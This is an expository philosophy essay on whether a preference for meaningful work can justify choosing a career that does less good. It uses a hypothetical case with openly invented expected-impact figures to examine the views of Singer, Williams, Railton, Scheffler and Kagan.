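# Whether a preference for meaningful work can justify doing less good

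## The question and a worked case

Some people could do more good in a job they would find empty than in one they would find meaningful. Philosophers who work on the ethics of career choice, a small field within moral philosophy, ask whether these people may take the meaningful job anyway, and how much good they may leave undone by doing so. They came to this question through a wider dispute, running since the early 1970s, over how much morality can require of a person. Most of those who write about meaningful work define it as work that the worker finds worth doing for its own sake; some add that it must really be worth doing.

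Lange (2016), in *Should You Switch to an Altruistic Career?*, put the question to a philosophy student about to finish a doctorate, who can take a post at a prestigious university or a job helping people who are very badly off. The choice matters a good deal, he argues, because a career lasts around 80,000 hours. 80,000 Hours' *How to balance impact and doing what you love*, a short guide from a non-profit that advises people on careers that help others, says that doing good and enjoying one's work conflict less than people tend to suppose, because someone who enjoys a job is more likely to excel at it for decades. But it grants that real conflicts arise, and that most of its readers treat making a difference as one career goal among several.

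### Ana's two offers

Ana is a hypothetical person with two job offers, and the numbers here are invented. She can restore objects for a museum, which she finds meaningful and which does 20 units of good a year for other people. Or she can manage records for a vaccine programme, work she finds empty. The records job has a 10% chance of doing 1,200 units of good a year and otherwise does none.

We can compare the two jobs by their expected impact. To calculate a job's expected impact, we multiply the good it would do in each possible outcome by the chance of that outcome, then add up the results.

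Records job: (0.10 × 1,200) + (0.90 × 0) = 120 units a year

Museum job: 1.00 × 20 = 20 units a year

The records job would give other people an expected 100 more units of well-being a year than the museum job. Ana's own well-being would be 4 units a year lower in the records job, and a unit of her well-being is the same size as a unit of anyone else's. So other people would gain an expected 25 units for every unit she gives up.

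The figures already allow for whoever would have filled each post in Ana's place, and for the risk that boredom makes her careless or drives her out early. Nobody has figures this precise for a real job, but they help separate doubts about measurement from doubts about duty, which real and published cases often mix. Cholbi (2020), in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, describes Gina, a biochemist who must choose between laboratory research she would enjoy and lobbying for a drug that could prolong the lives of hundreds of children a year. Plenty of her classmates could do the lobbying equally well. A reader who thinks Gina is allowed to turn it down could be moved by her love of the laboratory, or just by the thought that someone else will do the job. In Ana's case, only the love of the work remains as a reason, because the 100 units would be lost if she said no.

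Neither of Ana's jobs is wrong in itself. Cholbi treats wrongful careers, such as assassin or torturer, as a separate case, along with wrongful jobs within respectable careers, such as keeping the Mafia's books. If Ana's museum asked her to clean up looted antiquities for sale, her love of the craft would have to justify taking part in wrongdoing, which is different from justifying doing less good than she could, and harder.

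She is also lucky to have the choice. A commenter on Lange's essay objected that only a fraction of the world's workers choose a career at all, and the rest take what they can get. This is a fair point about who faces the question, but the question still matters because, as another commenter replied, the few who have a choice can do a great deal.

### Good, duty and reason

Three questions about Ana are easy to confuse. Which job would do the most good? Which job, if either, is she morally required to take? Which job does she have most reason to take overall, once her own life counts along with everything else?

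The arithmetic shows only which job does more good. MacAskill (2014) keeps that question apart from the question of duty when he writes about choosing among altruistic careers. The small literature before him had mostly asked whether a person may pursue a non-altruistic career, while he asks which altruistic careers are better than others. A ranking of that kind can place the records job first without implying that Ana would do wrong to take the other one.

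Ana needs a moral theory to derive a duty from the ranking, and consequentialism is the best known of those that would give her one. Consequentialists hold that only consequences determine whether an act is right. In the classic version, an act is right only if nothing else the person could do would bring about a greater balance of good over bad, with everyone's good counting equally. Ana's own 4 units count like anyone else's, so the records job comes out ahead by 96 units instead of 100, and she must take it. (This assumes that what matters is expected consequences. Some consequentialists go by actual consequences, and for them there is a 90% chance that the museum will turn out to have been the right choice, though Ana could not have known it.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives a similar example, in which its author chose to teach philosophy instead of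 working for an aid agency. That choice probably failed to maximise the good, but most people would still say it was the author's to make.

Someone who isn't a consequentialist can reach the consequentialist's verdict on Ana. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* (2024), Thomas Hurka gives the example of W. D. Ross, who believed in separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but also held that we must produce as much good as we can when none of these duties is at stake.

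Most people would probably say that the records job goes beyond Ana's duty. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning that they are good to do but not morally required. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), David Heyd traces the modern discussion to a 1958 article by J. O. Urmson. Urmson argued that the usual sorting of acts into obligatory, permitted and forbidden has no proper place for a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. The soldier's act is far better than other permitted acts, but nobody could have demanded it. If the records job is supererogatory, Ana does something good by accepting it and nothing wrong by declining, though the gap of 100 units remains.

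Suppose, then, that Ana has no duty to take the records job. Philosophers who agree about that still disagree about what she should do, all things considered. Hurka describes two camps, both of which can accept every number in the case. Michael Slote and Douglas Portmore allow a person's non-moral reasons, such as those of self-interest, to outweigh her moral ones. If Ana's non-moral reasons do, she ought overall to restore objects, although she would be morally free to take the records job. Elizabeth Harman and Brian McElwee allow the moral reasons to outweigh the non-moral ones. Ana then ought overall to take the records job, and declining it would be a mistake but not a moral wrong, because of what she would have to give up to take it.

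Hurka objects to both views. Each leaves Ana with one option that goes against the balance of her reasons, yet many people would say that neither someone who volunteers nor someone who declines is irrational. Both views treat the loss to Ana as a requiring reason, one that would make an act required if nothing opposed it. One remedy is to treat it instead as a permitting reason, which can make an act permissible but never required, so that Ana could reasonably choose either option.

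Darwall (2017) uses accountability to explain how weighty moral reasons could favour an act without making it a duty. On his account, calling an act obligatory is a claim about what people can hold one another to, and moral reasons in the act's favour, however many there are, do not establish that claim by themselves. A friend who tells Ana that the vaccine job would be the better choice is giving her advice. If he adds that refusing it would be wrong, he is telling her that she would be open to blame.

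Ana wants a justification for her choice, not just an excuse. On the standard account, which Bruno (2022) questions in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, a person with a justification has done nothing wrong, while a person with a full excuse has done wrong but does not deserve blame. In his example of an excuse, Iggy sweetens a friend's coffee, not knowing that somebody has poisoned the sugar. Ana's wish for meaningful work could be either a justification or an excuse. If decades of empty work are so hard to face that blaming her for refusing them would be harsh, she would be excused, but her choice would still be wrong. To justify her choice, the meaning of the work, or what its loss would do to her, has to make taking the museum job permissible for someone who knows exactly what she is passing up.

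Bruno doubts that excuses and justifications divide so neatly, partly because of a case he borrows from Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, can treat a patient's skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it, or with drug B or C. One of B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which. Jill should clearly prescribe A, even though one of the other drugs would be better. Her ignorance changes what she ought to do, not just whether anyone may blame her. If that is right, it also supports judging Ana's offers by their expected impact, which depends on the chances she can see when she chooses.

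### Partiality and the demandingness objection

Ana would be putting a smaller good of her own ahead of a larger good for strangers. Philosophers call this partiality, which Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, defines as the special concern we have for ourselves and for people with whom we have some special personal relationship. Partiality can be a duty, as when parents look after their own children first, but most people think partiality towards oneself is only ever permitted. So Ana's defender only has to show that she is permitted to favour herself.

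The usual argument for this permission is the demandingness objection, which holds that a moral theory is mistaken if it requires too much sacrifice. If Ana goes to the museum, the people the vaccine programme might have reached lose 120 units a year in expectation, yet nobody describes her freedom to choose as too demanding on them. David Sobel has argued that the objection therefore assumes a distinction between the harms a theory requires people to suffer and the harms it merely allows, which consequentialists reject. Hurka disagrees. He says a duty not to kill an innocent person even to save your own life is demanding, although it only requires you to let yourself die. On his account, only losses to the person bound by the duty count.

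Even so, the objection begins as a feeling, not yet an argument, that some demand is excessive. Kagan (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, complained that most moral philosophers introduce a permission to do less than the best without defending it.

It is also unclear how well the objection fits Ana. Four units is a small loss compared with 100, and nobody is asking her to give up her life or her legs. But she would bear this loss every year. Over forty years she would give up 160 units so that others could gain 4,000 in expectation. The ratio is still 25 to 1, but the total sacrifice is large. Some of the writers Hurka discusses think a person's permission to favour herself gets stronger as her total sacrifice grows.

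### What the preference reports

So far the case for the museum has rested on 4 units of well-being. But when Ana says "I prefer meaningful work", she may mean something other than well-being, and the arguments for letting her act on her preference do not all apply to the same meaning.

She may be reporting only a passing liking, which is the weakest thing she could mean. Pummer (2025), in *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, imagines that you can save a stranger from a falling boulder by pressing a button, and the only thing against pressing it is that you would rather not at the moment. You must still press it. Lange (2024), in *Partiality and Meaning*, likewise denies that people may do less good merely because they don't feel like doing more.

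Or she may mean that her life would go better at the museum. This is a claim about her well-being, the only reading that the 4 units measure. Her loss from not working there would count against the benefit to others, just as a pay cut or a bad back would, though it may be larger.

She may mean that restoration is a personal project, an aim or activity that is central to who she is and gives her life meaning. Giving up a project usually hurts, but the loss is more than the hurt. Someone who loses the work she built her life around has still lost something, even if something else makes her just as happy.

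A commitment is different again, because it depends on what Ana has already undertaken. She may have trained for years, or told the museum that she would see a collection through. In a 2016 essay, Lange treats projects as growing out of commitments, and he observes that philosophy is less of a project for a student who has just begun a degree than for a professor with decades behind her. Someone choosing a first job therefore has less commitment to appeal to than someone being asked to leave a job she has held for twenty years.

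Finally, Ana may be judging that restoring old objects is worth doing, which is a claim about the work and not about herself. If the museum's collection turned out to be forgeries, she might have been wrong about the work's worth even though she had enjoyed every day of it. Counting this judgement in her favour also risks double counting, because the 20 units already include whatever the objects do for visitors. It adds to her case only if the work has some value beyond its benefit to other people, or if doing worthwhile work matters to Ana's life in a way that her well-being does not capture.

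We can find out which of these she means by supposing that the vaccine programme raises her pay until she is 4 units better off and joining would no longer leave her worse off. If she was concerned only about her well-being, she no longer has an objection. If restoration is her project, or she has promised to finish the collection, she still has her reason to stay. Pummer thinks a person may sometimes decline a career that would be better both for others and for herself, even when no project is at stake, because the choice between two very different lives is hers to make.

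## Singer's demand and Williams's defence of personal projects, 1972 to 1984

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal, now Bangladesh. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the rest of the world had so far given about £65 million. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries could not justify this response. He wrote mostly about giving money, but he saw that his argument also applied to how people spend their working lives.

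### Singer's two principles

Singer begins with the premise that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He adds that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering, so they ought to keep helping until further help would require a comparable sacrifice. Such a sacrifice could mean causing something else about as bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a moral good of similar importance.

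This is the strong version of the principle, and Singer thinks it is correct. He thinks nobody could deny a weaker version: if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do so. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, because muddy clothes don't matter compared with a child's death. Singer argues that even the weaker principle would make much of what people call charity a duty. The money someone spends on clothes just to look well dressed could keep another person from starving, so it is wrong not to give it away.

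Neither version makes an exception for distance, or for the number of other people who could help. Singer imagines a reader who thinks he need give only £5, because £5 from everyone in his position would be enough for the refugees. That would be sound if everyone else were giving £5, but they aren't, so he will prevent more suffering by giving more. Singer accepts that other people's actual gifts matter, because they change how much help is still needed. Gina, the biochemist whose classmates could lobby as well as she could, can therefore cite them as a reason to decline the job only if one of them will actually take it.

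Singer concludes that, given the state of the world, we ought to be "working full time to relieve great suffering" of the kind that famine causes. He mentions as a mitigating circumstance that people who wear themselves out become less effective. This gives Ana a reason to take holidays, and perhaps to avoid a job she would do badly, but the figures in her case already include the effects of boredom on her work.

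### Applying the principles to Ana

Singer writes as if we knew what our help would achieve, but Ana's records job will probably achieve nothing. The natural way to extend his principle is to use expected impact, which for the records job is 120 units a year. By taking that job, Ana would sacrifice 4 units of her own well-being and the 20 units that the museum job would provide for others, a total of 24.

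Is 24 comparable to 120? Singer thinks the strong principle seems to require people to give until they reach the level of marginal utility, where giving more would cause as much suffering as it relieved. By that standard Ana must take the records job. She would still have to take it if its chance of success were 3%, because it would then do an expected 36 units. At 2% it would do 24, exactly as much as she would sacrifice, and she could choose either job. ("Comparable" is a looser word than "equal", so a lenient reader might release her a little above 2%.)

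Ana's wish for meaningful work counts under the strong principle, but only as much as an equal loss to a stranger would. In a later postscript, Singer rejected the philosopher John Arthur's suggestion that we may give our own interests extra weight simply because they are ours. He granted that it may normally be better for everyone if each of us looks after our own life first. But he thought this was only a rule for running society well, and that the extreme evil of starvation overrides it.

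The weaker principle gives a different result. *Study Guide Peter Singer's Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, from the online textbook Utilitarianism.net, lays out this version of the argument, including the premise that many of our consumer purchases are morally insignificant. It is much harder to believe that forty years of work are morally insignificant. Singer let his readers decide, within limits, what is morally significant. If Ana sincerely judges that a meaningful working life is morally significant, the weaker principle does not require her to take the records job. She would still have to give away the money she spends on things that don't matter by her own standards.

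But the weaker principle protects her too well, because once her loss counts as significant, it no longer matters how much good she could do elsewhere. She could keep the museum job even if the records job would do 12 million units a year. Giving up the 20 units for other people is arguably a significant sacrifice too, so those units alone might be enough to release her from the duty to help. Singer came to think the principle was too weak because it lets people avoid that duty too easily.

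The pond example supports the strong principle less than it may seem to, because the rescuer loses only clean clothes and both principles require the rescue. It doesn't show whether someone must help when they would lose something that matters. For those cases, Singer relies on the idea that moral judgement must be impartial. When critics object that hardly anyone judges people so severely, he replies that how people judge has no bearing on whether his conclusion is true. He takes more seriously the worry, which he finds in Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, that people will ignore a moral code that demands too much. But he says this worry concerns what we should require of others, so it doesn't answer Ana's question about what she ought to do herself.

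### George the chemist

Utilitarianism is the theory that most directly supports a demand like Singer's. Utilitarians are consequentialists who measure consequences by happiness or well-being. J. J. C. Smart defended the theory in the first half of *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), and Bernard Williams attacked it in the second half, *A Critique of Utilitarianism*.

Williams asks us to imagine George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes these weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples, who will probably push the research along faster. The older chemist wants George to have the job partly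 because he is uneasy about the other candidate's zeal.

A utilitarian should find it obvious that George ought to take the job. Williams thinks that answer is wrong. He also objects to the utilitarian's reasoning, because it leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what other people do.

Williams thinks a utilitarian cannot avoid the conclusion that George should take the job by counting how miserable he would be in the laboratory. George would be miserable because he believed he was doing wrong, and if the utilitarian sum favours the job, that belief is mistaken by utilitarian standards. A strict utilitarian therefore has good reason to give the misery no weight. George's reluctance also expresses his view that the work is wrong, and he does not see it as just an unpleasant feeling. Someone who treats it as a discomfort to weigh against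 others has already taken up the utilitarian point of view.

Williams's main argument concerns how utilitarianism weighs a person's own aims. He calls almost any aim a project, including the desire for food for one's family. A utilitarian's project is to satisfy as many projects as possible, so people must have other projects, or there would be nothing to satisfy. Williams adds that people usually find happiness by being absorbed in something other than the pursuit of happiness. He calls the projects that matter most deeply to them commitments, which are close to what other writers mean by personal projects. Yet a utilitarian making a decision must count his own commitments as one set of satisfactions among everyone's. If other people's projects make the total greater when he gives up his own, he has to do so, even if he has built his life around them.

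Williams finds this demand absurd. It makes the person into "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and a decision that produces the best outcome, when his decisions should come from the convictions he takes most seriously. Williams calls this an attack on the person's integrity in the most literal sense, meaning the unity between what someone cares about and what he does. He objects to treating the commitment as an item to count at all, so the utilitarian can't answer him by counting the pain of giving it up.

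### From George to Ana

George and Ana would both like to refuse the job that does more good. George thinks it would be wrong to do his, while Ana has no moral objection to working on vaccine records but finds the work meaningless. Much of Williams's defence of George depends on George's moral objection.

Williams's argument about feelings, for example, does not carry over to a preference for meaningful work. If Ana dreads the records office, her dread is not a judgement that working there would be wrong. We can therefore count it as 4 units of lost well-being without mistaking her conscience for discomfort.

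The idea that we are specially responsible for our own actions does not help Ana either. The utilitarian wants George to do weapons research himself so that a more dangerous man won't. Ana has no such rival to hold back, and managing records would not make her party to anything she condemns. Her main question is the wider one of where to limit our apparently boundless obligation to improve the world. Williams calls this a real question but sets it aside because it does not bear on cases like George's.

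The argument about commitments applies better to Ana, because a commitment need not be a moral cause. Williams says that people can be committed to a career, to their own genius or to the pursuit of danger, so Ana could be committed to restoration. In one respect she might lose more than George, because she would have to stop doing the thing she cares about. He could take the laboratory job, work as slowly as he dared, and still oppose such weapons in the rest of his life. In another respect he might lose more, because he would be working against his cause rather than just leaving it.

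Marshall (2025), in a master's thesis, reads Williams more narrowly, as defending only motives connected with a person's ethical judgements and not other private desires. On this reading, Ana's attachment qualifies only if it rests on an ethical judgement, such as the belief that we owe it to past craftsmen to preserve what they made. George's case fits this reading well, but the pursuit of danger fits it less easily, unless "ethical" covers any serious view about how to live, in which case Ana's devotion to her craft could qualify too.

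Even on the more generous reading, Williams's argument doesn't cover mere tastes. He says that many people's cultural and aesthetic interests are just tastes among others, and that for many sorts of projects it is perfectly reasonable for the utilitarian to answer that the sum has already included them. If Ana simply enjoys restoration more than office work, he gives her no defence against the figures. She needs to have built a good part of her life around restoration.

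Williams does not say how much good a commitment can outweigh, but his other example shows there is a limit. Jim, a visitor to a small South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty innocent people. Their captain offers to spare nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but denies that this is obvious. If saving nineteen lives can outweigh Jim's objection to killing, a large enough benefit from the vaccine programme could presumably outweigh a woman's love of restoration. Williams gives no way to tell whether 100 units a year is large enough.

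### Ground projects

In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976, reprinted 1981), Williams explained why some projects matter so much. We have most of our desires on the assumption that we will be alive. For example, we want dinner because we expect to be here this evening. But some desires give us a reason to go on living, and Williams calls these categorical desires. According to Piper's *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a categorical desire amounts to what Williams calls a ground project when it is closely bound up with the person's existence, gives her life meaning, carries her into the future, and may conflict radically with morality. Williams holds that to have a character is to have such projects. They need not be selfish, and may even require self-sacrifice.

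Williams concludes that it can become unreasonable to expect someone to give up a ground project for the sake of the impartial good, because without the project she might have no reason to want to be part of the world whose good she is supposed to promote.

Ana does not need a grand ambition to use this argument, since Williams says the concerns that keep a person going "may be of a relatively everyday kind". Repairing old objects could be such a concern, but it must actually keep her going, which is a harder condition to meet. If she would spend a few disappointed years in the records office and then take up the cello, restoration was not her ground project, or at least not her only one. A restorer of twenty years who could not imagine her life without the work has a far better claim. Her claim would justify a much greater sacrifice of other people's good than ordinary job satisfaction could,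 but few people who want meaningful work want it in this way.

The people the vaccine programme might save have ground projects too, and death would end all of those projects. Williams can answer that Ana relates to her own project from the inside, as the source of her actions, rather than as one among many. That explains why the sacrifice is different for her, but it does not show that the others lack a claim to her help.

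### Railton's reply

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, Williams tried in much of his work to see how we can theorise about morality without estranging people from what they care about most. Railton, who defended consequentialism, took up the same problem in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) and compared two husbands.

John takes excellent care of his wife, Anne. When a friend admires this, John explains that people should help those they are especially well placed to help, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else. Anne might be hurt by this explanation, because she would like him to do these things for her sake. Juan, asked the same question, says that he loves his wife, Linda, and that looking after her is almost a part of him. He adds, but only when the friend presses him about needier people, that the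 world is better when people can have close relationships, and that those who try to save the world alone tend to burn out.

Juan could be what Railton calls a sophisticated consequentialist, someone committed to living in the way that does the most good but not to any particular way of making decisions. Railton distinguishes two views that critics often confuse. Subjective consequentialists hold that we should try to work out which available act would do the most good and then do it. Objective consequentialists hold only that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the person chooses it. (Railton says he could make much the same argument with expected outcomes.) Someone may do more good by not always thinking about doing good, just as a tennis player obsessed with winning may win more often once he learns to love the game for its own sake.

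On Railton's account, Juan's love is genuine but conditional. He doesn't help Linda for the sake of the general good, but he would try to live differently if he came to believe that his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton compares this to ordinary attachments, which are real even though they may end if a friend moves away or a planned career turns out to be dull.

Ana can therefore love restoration for its own sake and spend whole days at the bench without thinking about expected impact. This partly answers Williams's complaint that utilitarians must see their own commitments as one satisfaction among others. But once the vaccine programme makes its offer, she has to ask whether her way of life still does the most good she can do. It does 96 units less good a year than the vaccine work would, even after we count her own loss, so if she is a sophisticated consequentialist, she should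 try to leave.

Railton does allow for attachments strong enough to make people knowingly do less than the best. In his example, Juan and Linda live apart and meet every other week. One week she seems low, so he makes an extra trip, although the fare would have done more good if he had sent it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says that Juan acts wrongly. But if Juan were the kind of man who would have sent the money, he might have been less devoted to Linda, more cynical and more self-centred, and might have done less good over his life. Juan may therefore have the best character available to him, even though it leads him to act wrongly here.

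The same could be true of Ana. Suppose that anyone able to walk away from a craft she loved would also be colder towards her family and friends. If that coldness would do them more than 96 units of harm a year, Ana should keep her devotion, though Railton would still say that she acts wrongly in turning down the records job. If it would do less harm than that, she should try to become someone who could leave. A harm of 96 units is hard to believe, given that the museum job does only 20 units of good for other people a year.

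Juan's decision to take a trip is also much smaller than Ana's choice of career. Railton's examples of when not to calculate include emergencies that leave no time to do so, choices too trivial to be worth the effort, and a self-conscious man who behaves awkwardly at parties because he keeps wondering how to act. None of these resembles Ana's choice. She has time to think, the choice will shape decades of her life, and she can weigh the two offers once and then forget about consequences while she works.

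Railton's theory of value could make the museum look better than Ana's figures do. He thinks happiness is only one of several things that are good in themselves, along with knowledge, beauty, autonomy and purposeful activity. Years of skilled restoration might contain a lot of these other goods. But these goods would have to add 96 units a year to change the result, and they would also count in the lives of the people the vaccine keeps alive.

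Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that Railton has not solved the problem for friendship. They object to the consequentialist's underlying disposition as well as his motives. Someone disposed to govern his friendships by whether they do the most good seems less than a friend, even if he never thinks about this when they are together. I would not expect a museum collection to be harmed by a restorer's willingness to leave if she could do more good elsewhere, and many devoted restorers would leave if the pay fell far enough. Railton's reply is therefore more convincing for work than for friendship. It is less convincing for a ground project, which is supposed to give someone a reason to live and can hardly do so if she is ready to give it up.

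Utilitarianism.net's *The Alienation Objection* presents Railton's answer alongside the subsumption strategy, which holds that a utilitarian's motives can already include direct concern for particular people and goods. Ana could then care about each object on her bench directly, not just because it serves the general good. She would still have to care about the people waiting for vaccines, and the strategy gives her own project no extra weight against theirs.

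Railton also argues, against Williams, that too much respect for existing projects has unfairly conservative results. Women's demands for equality disrupted the ground projects of many men but opened up better lives for many more people. How much morality disrupts anyone's life depends partly on how badly society is arranged. If governments ran adequate disaster relief, for instance, individuals would not have to keep interrupting their lives to provide it. A better-funded vaccine programme might not need Ana, but she has to decide as things stand, and if she says no, the post will be filled badly or not at all.

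Railton leaves Ana one other way to refuse. In a footnote he grants that it may not be reasonable, from a person's own standpoint, to do what is right when that would mean going against a project they could not abandon without "devastating the self". Refusing would still be morally wrong, though not necessarily blameworthy. Ana might therefore have most reason overall to stay at the museum, or be excused for staying, but she would not be morally justified.

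Samuel Scheffler proposed in 1982 that morality itself should include a permission to favour oneself. Railton replied that consequentialists could already allow people their own projects in practice. On this view, whether Ana may stay at the museum depends on the vaccine programme's chances. If the records job had a 1% chance of success, it would do an expected 12 units a year, and she could stay without doing anything wrong. If the chance were 10%, staying would be wrong, even though she would love the museum work just as much.

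## Scheffler's permission to favour oneself and Kagan's attack, 1982 to 1992

Railton can approve of Ana's staying at the museum only if staying does the most good. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) wanted to let people in her position stay even when leaving would do more good. He proposed an agent-centred prerogative, which permits each of us, within limits, to give our own interests more weight than an impartial count would.

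Scheffler began with Williams's complaint that utilitarians make people's own projects dispensable. He thought Williams had put it too broadly, because almost every moral theory requires people to drop their projects if things get bad enough for others. Scheffler thought consequentialism was distinctive in letting people give time and energy to their projects only in strict proportion to the impersonal value of doing so. People don't come to care about things in that proportion, and Ana, for example, did not take up restoration after ranking it against vaccination.

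Apart from this permission, Scheffler's theory stays close to consequentialism. Ana may always do what is best overall, so taking the records job would be supererogatory. Many other theories forbid certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, even when they would produce the best outcome. Scheffler left out these prohibitions because he could not find a good rationale for them, and Kagan later used this omission against him.

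Scheffler considered a simpler permission, which would give each person a fixed share of time, perhaps half, to use as they liked. He rejected it because it would divide everyone into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist. Ana could do anything in her free half, however cruel, and her own projects would get no special weight in the other half. He thought the permission should depend instead on how much good is at stake and how much the person would have to give up.

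### The multiplier

Suppose Ana prefers one outcome but could bring about a better one. Scheffler's test compares how much worse her preferred outcome is (the shortfall) with how much she would sacrifice to bring about the better one. She may choose the worse outcome unless the shortfall exceeds her sacrifice "by more than the specified proportion". If we call that proportion M, the natural reading is that the shortfall may be at most M times the sacrifice.

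Ana's own 4 units count towards the shortfall, as they did in the consequentialist's sum.

Shortfall: 100 − 4 = 96 units a year

Smallest M that lets her stay: 96 ÷ 4 = 24

Kagan called Scheffler's wording garbled because, taken literally, it compares the difference between two amounts with a proportion. He restated the rule so that others' loss may be at most M times the agent's gain. In a 1992 essay added to the revised edition of his book, Scheffler also compared the loss to others with the loss to the agent. On this version, Ana needs an M of 100 ÷ 4, or 25. The values of M required by the two versions always differ by 1, because the shortfall is the loss to others minus the agent's own sacrifice.

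The later version is easier to interpret. M is the weight Ana may give to a unit of her own well-being when a unit of a stranger's counts as 1. If M is 1, she must be impartial and the test gives the ordinary consequentialist answer. The M she needs rises as the vaccine programme's chances improve and falls as her own sacrifice grows.

| Chance that the vaccine job succeeds | Loss to others if Ana stays | M needed if she would sacrifice 4 units | M needed if she would sacrifice 10 units |
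|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 10% | 100 | 25 | 10 |
| 35% | 400 | 100 | 40 |
| 100% | 1,180 | 295 | 118 |

At 2%, an M of 1 is enough, which is why Singer's strong principle also allowed her to choose the museum at that point. If the M needed is below 1, even an impartial count favours the museum. The length of her career makes no difference, because her loss and other people's grow in proportion.

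Suppose higher pay made up for all the well-being Ana would lose by leaving. If sacrifice means only lost well-being, her sacrifice would be zero, and no value of M would permit her to stay. To justify staying, she would need something like the autonomy-based permission that Pummer later defended.

Her sacrifice may include more than well-being, though. In *The Appeal to Cost* (1989), a chapter of his book *The Limits of Morality*, Kagan suggests understanding cost as a loss to a person's ability to promote her interests. If restoration is one of Ana's interests in its own right, extra pay might not make up for losing it. But the multiplier does not depend on whether an interest is worth having. As Kagan points out, a rule of this kind limits how much others may lose by a person's projects, but not which projects she may pursue. Someone who would lose 4 units by giving up an undemanding job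 with long lunches would have the same permission as Ana.

Scheffler also requires the preferred option to pass the test against every better alternative. Suppose M is 30 and a clinic offers Ana a third job, repairing its equipment. The job would do 60 units of good a year, and she would like it almost as much as the museum, losing only 1 unit by moving. She could turn down the records job for the museum, since that needs an M of only 25. But turning down the clinic for the museum would deprive other people of 40 units to save her 1, so she must leave the museum. She may then stop at the clinic, because if she moved on to the records job she would lose another 3 units and others would gain 60, a ratio of 20. Someone who wants to keep meaningful work therefore has to compare it with the compromises open to her as well as with the most useful job.

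Promises limit the permission too. Scheffler suggests that when people voluntarily take on an obligation, they ordinarily give up their freedom to favour themselves over those they are bound to. If Ana had already promised to join the vaccine programme, she could break her word to produce a better outcome overall, but not just because she missed the museum.

### Why M has no agreed value

Scheffler never says how large M is. In a footnote he lists this question among those a full account would have to answer, along with whether some sacrifices are so great that nobody can be required to make them, whatever the stakes. By 1992 he was calling the formula a rough gesture and its mathematical precision wholly artificial.

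We could try to work out M from cases where people feel sure of the answer. Kagan observes that most of us believe we need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that paying would lower a well-off person's well-being by 1 unit and raise the stranger's by 1,000. Then M must be at least 1,000. Most of us also think we must ruin our clothes to save the child in Singer's pond. If ruining them lowers our well-being by a twentieth of a unit, M must be below 20,000. Any value between these limits would let Ana stay at the museum, even if the vaccine job were certain to succeed.

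But an M of 1,000 would also let someone refuse a minute of pain that would spare a stranger sixteen hours of it, which seems callous. With an M of 25, he would have to accept the pain, but he would also have to die if his death would save twenty-six strangers, assuming their lives are worth as much as his. Most people would call that heroic, not required. It is hard to find one multiplier that gives plausible answers for both small and large sacrifices. In *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory*, Mulgan (1997) raised a new objection to Scheffler's account and offered an improved version of the permission that abandons proportionality.

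Even if some value of M fit all our judgements, it would only describe them. To derive M, we would need a reason for the permission that also determines how large the permission should be.

### The personal point of view

Scheffler looked for a rationale for the permission to favour oneself that would hold whether or not consequentialism destroys people's integrity. He had discussed the integrity charge with Railton and thought a reply like Railton's might succeed, so he left that dispute open.

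Scheffler bases this permission on what he calls the independence of the personal point of view. People care about their own projects independently of how those projects rank impersonally, and usually out of proportion to that ranking. Ana can agree that a working vaccine programme matters more to the world than a mended jug and still care more about the jug, without misjudging the value of either. Scheffler thinks a moral theory should take account of this fact.

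Consequentialists can do so by what he calls the maximisation strategy. They count the hardship of giving up a project when they rank outcomes, and then try to let as many people as possible succeed in their projects. Ana's attachment counts as 4 units in the total, alongside the projects of the people waiting for vaccines. It has no further bearing on what she may do.

Scheffler's own proposal follows what he calls the liberation strategy. It lets Ana act on her concern more than its weight in the total good would allow. Someone who adopts this strategy thinks the independence of Ana's point of view matters because of how people are moved to act, as well as what makes their lives go well.

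Scheffler says the second strategy is a rational response to one feature of persons, given one view of why that feature matters. He does not claim to have proved it better than the first, and he accepts that people with different ultimate moral attitudes may choose the first. He also concedes that his rationale could support permissions to favour oneself by very different amounts. Even an egoist, who thinks people may always put themselves first, could appeal to it. So it does not establish whether Ana may give her own well-being twice the weight of other people's, twenty-five times the weight, or unlimited weight.

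### Kagan's case against the permission

Kagan reviewed Scheffler's book in 1984 together with work by David Heyd and Thomas Nagel. He argued that intuition alone cannot justify the permission to do less than the best. In his view, a proper defence must allow that some sacrifices are required, or it will lead to egoism, and it must also permit people to make the sacrifices that are not required.

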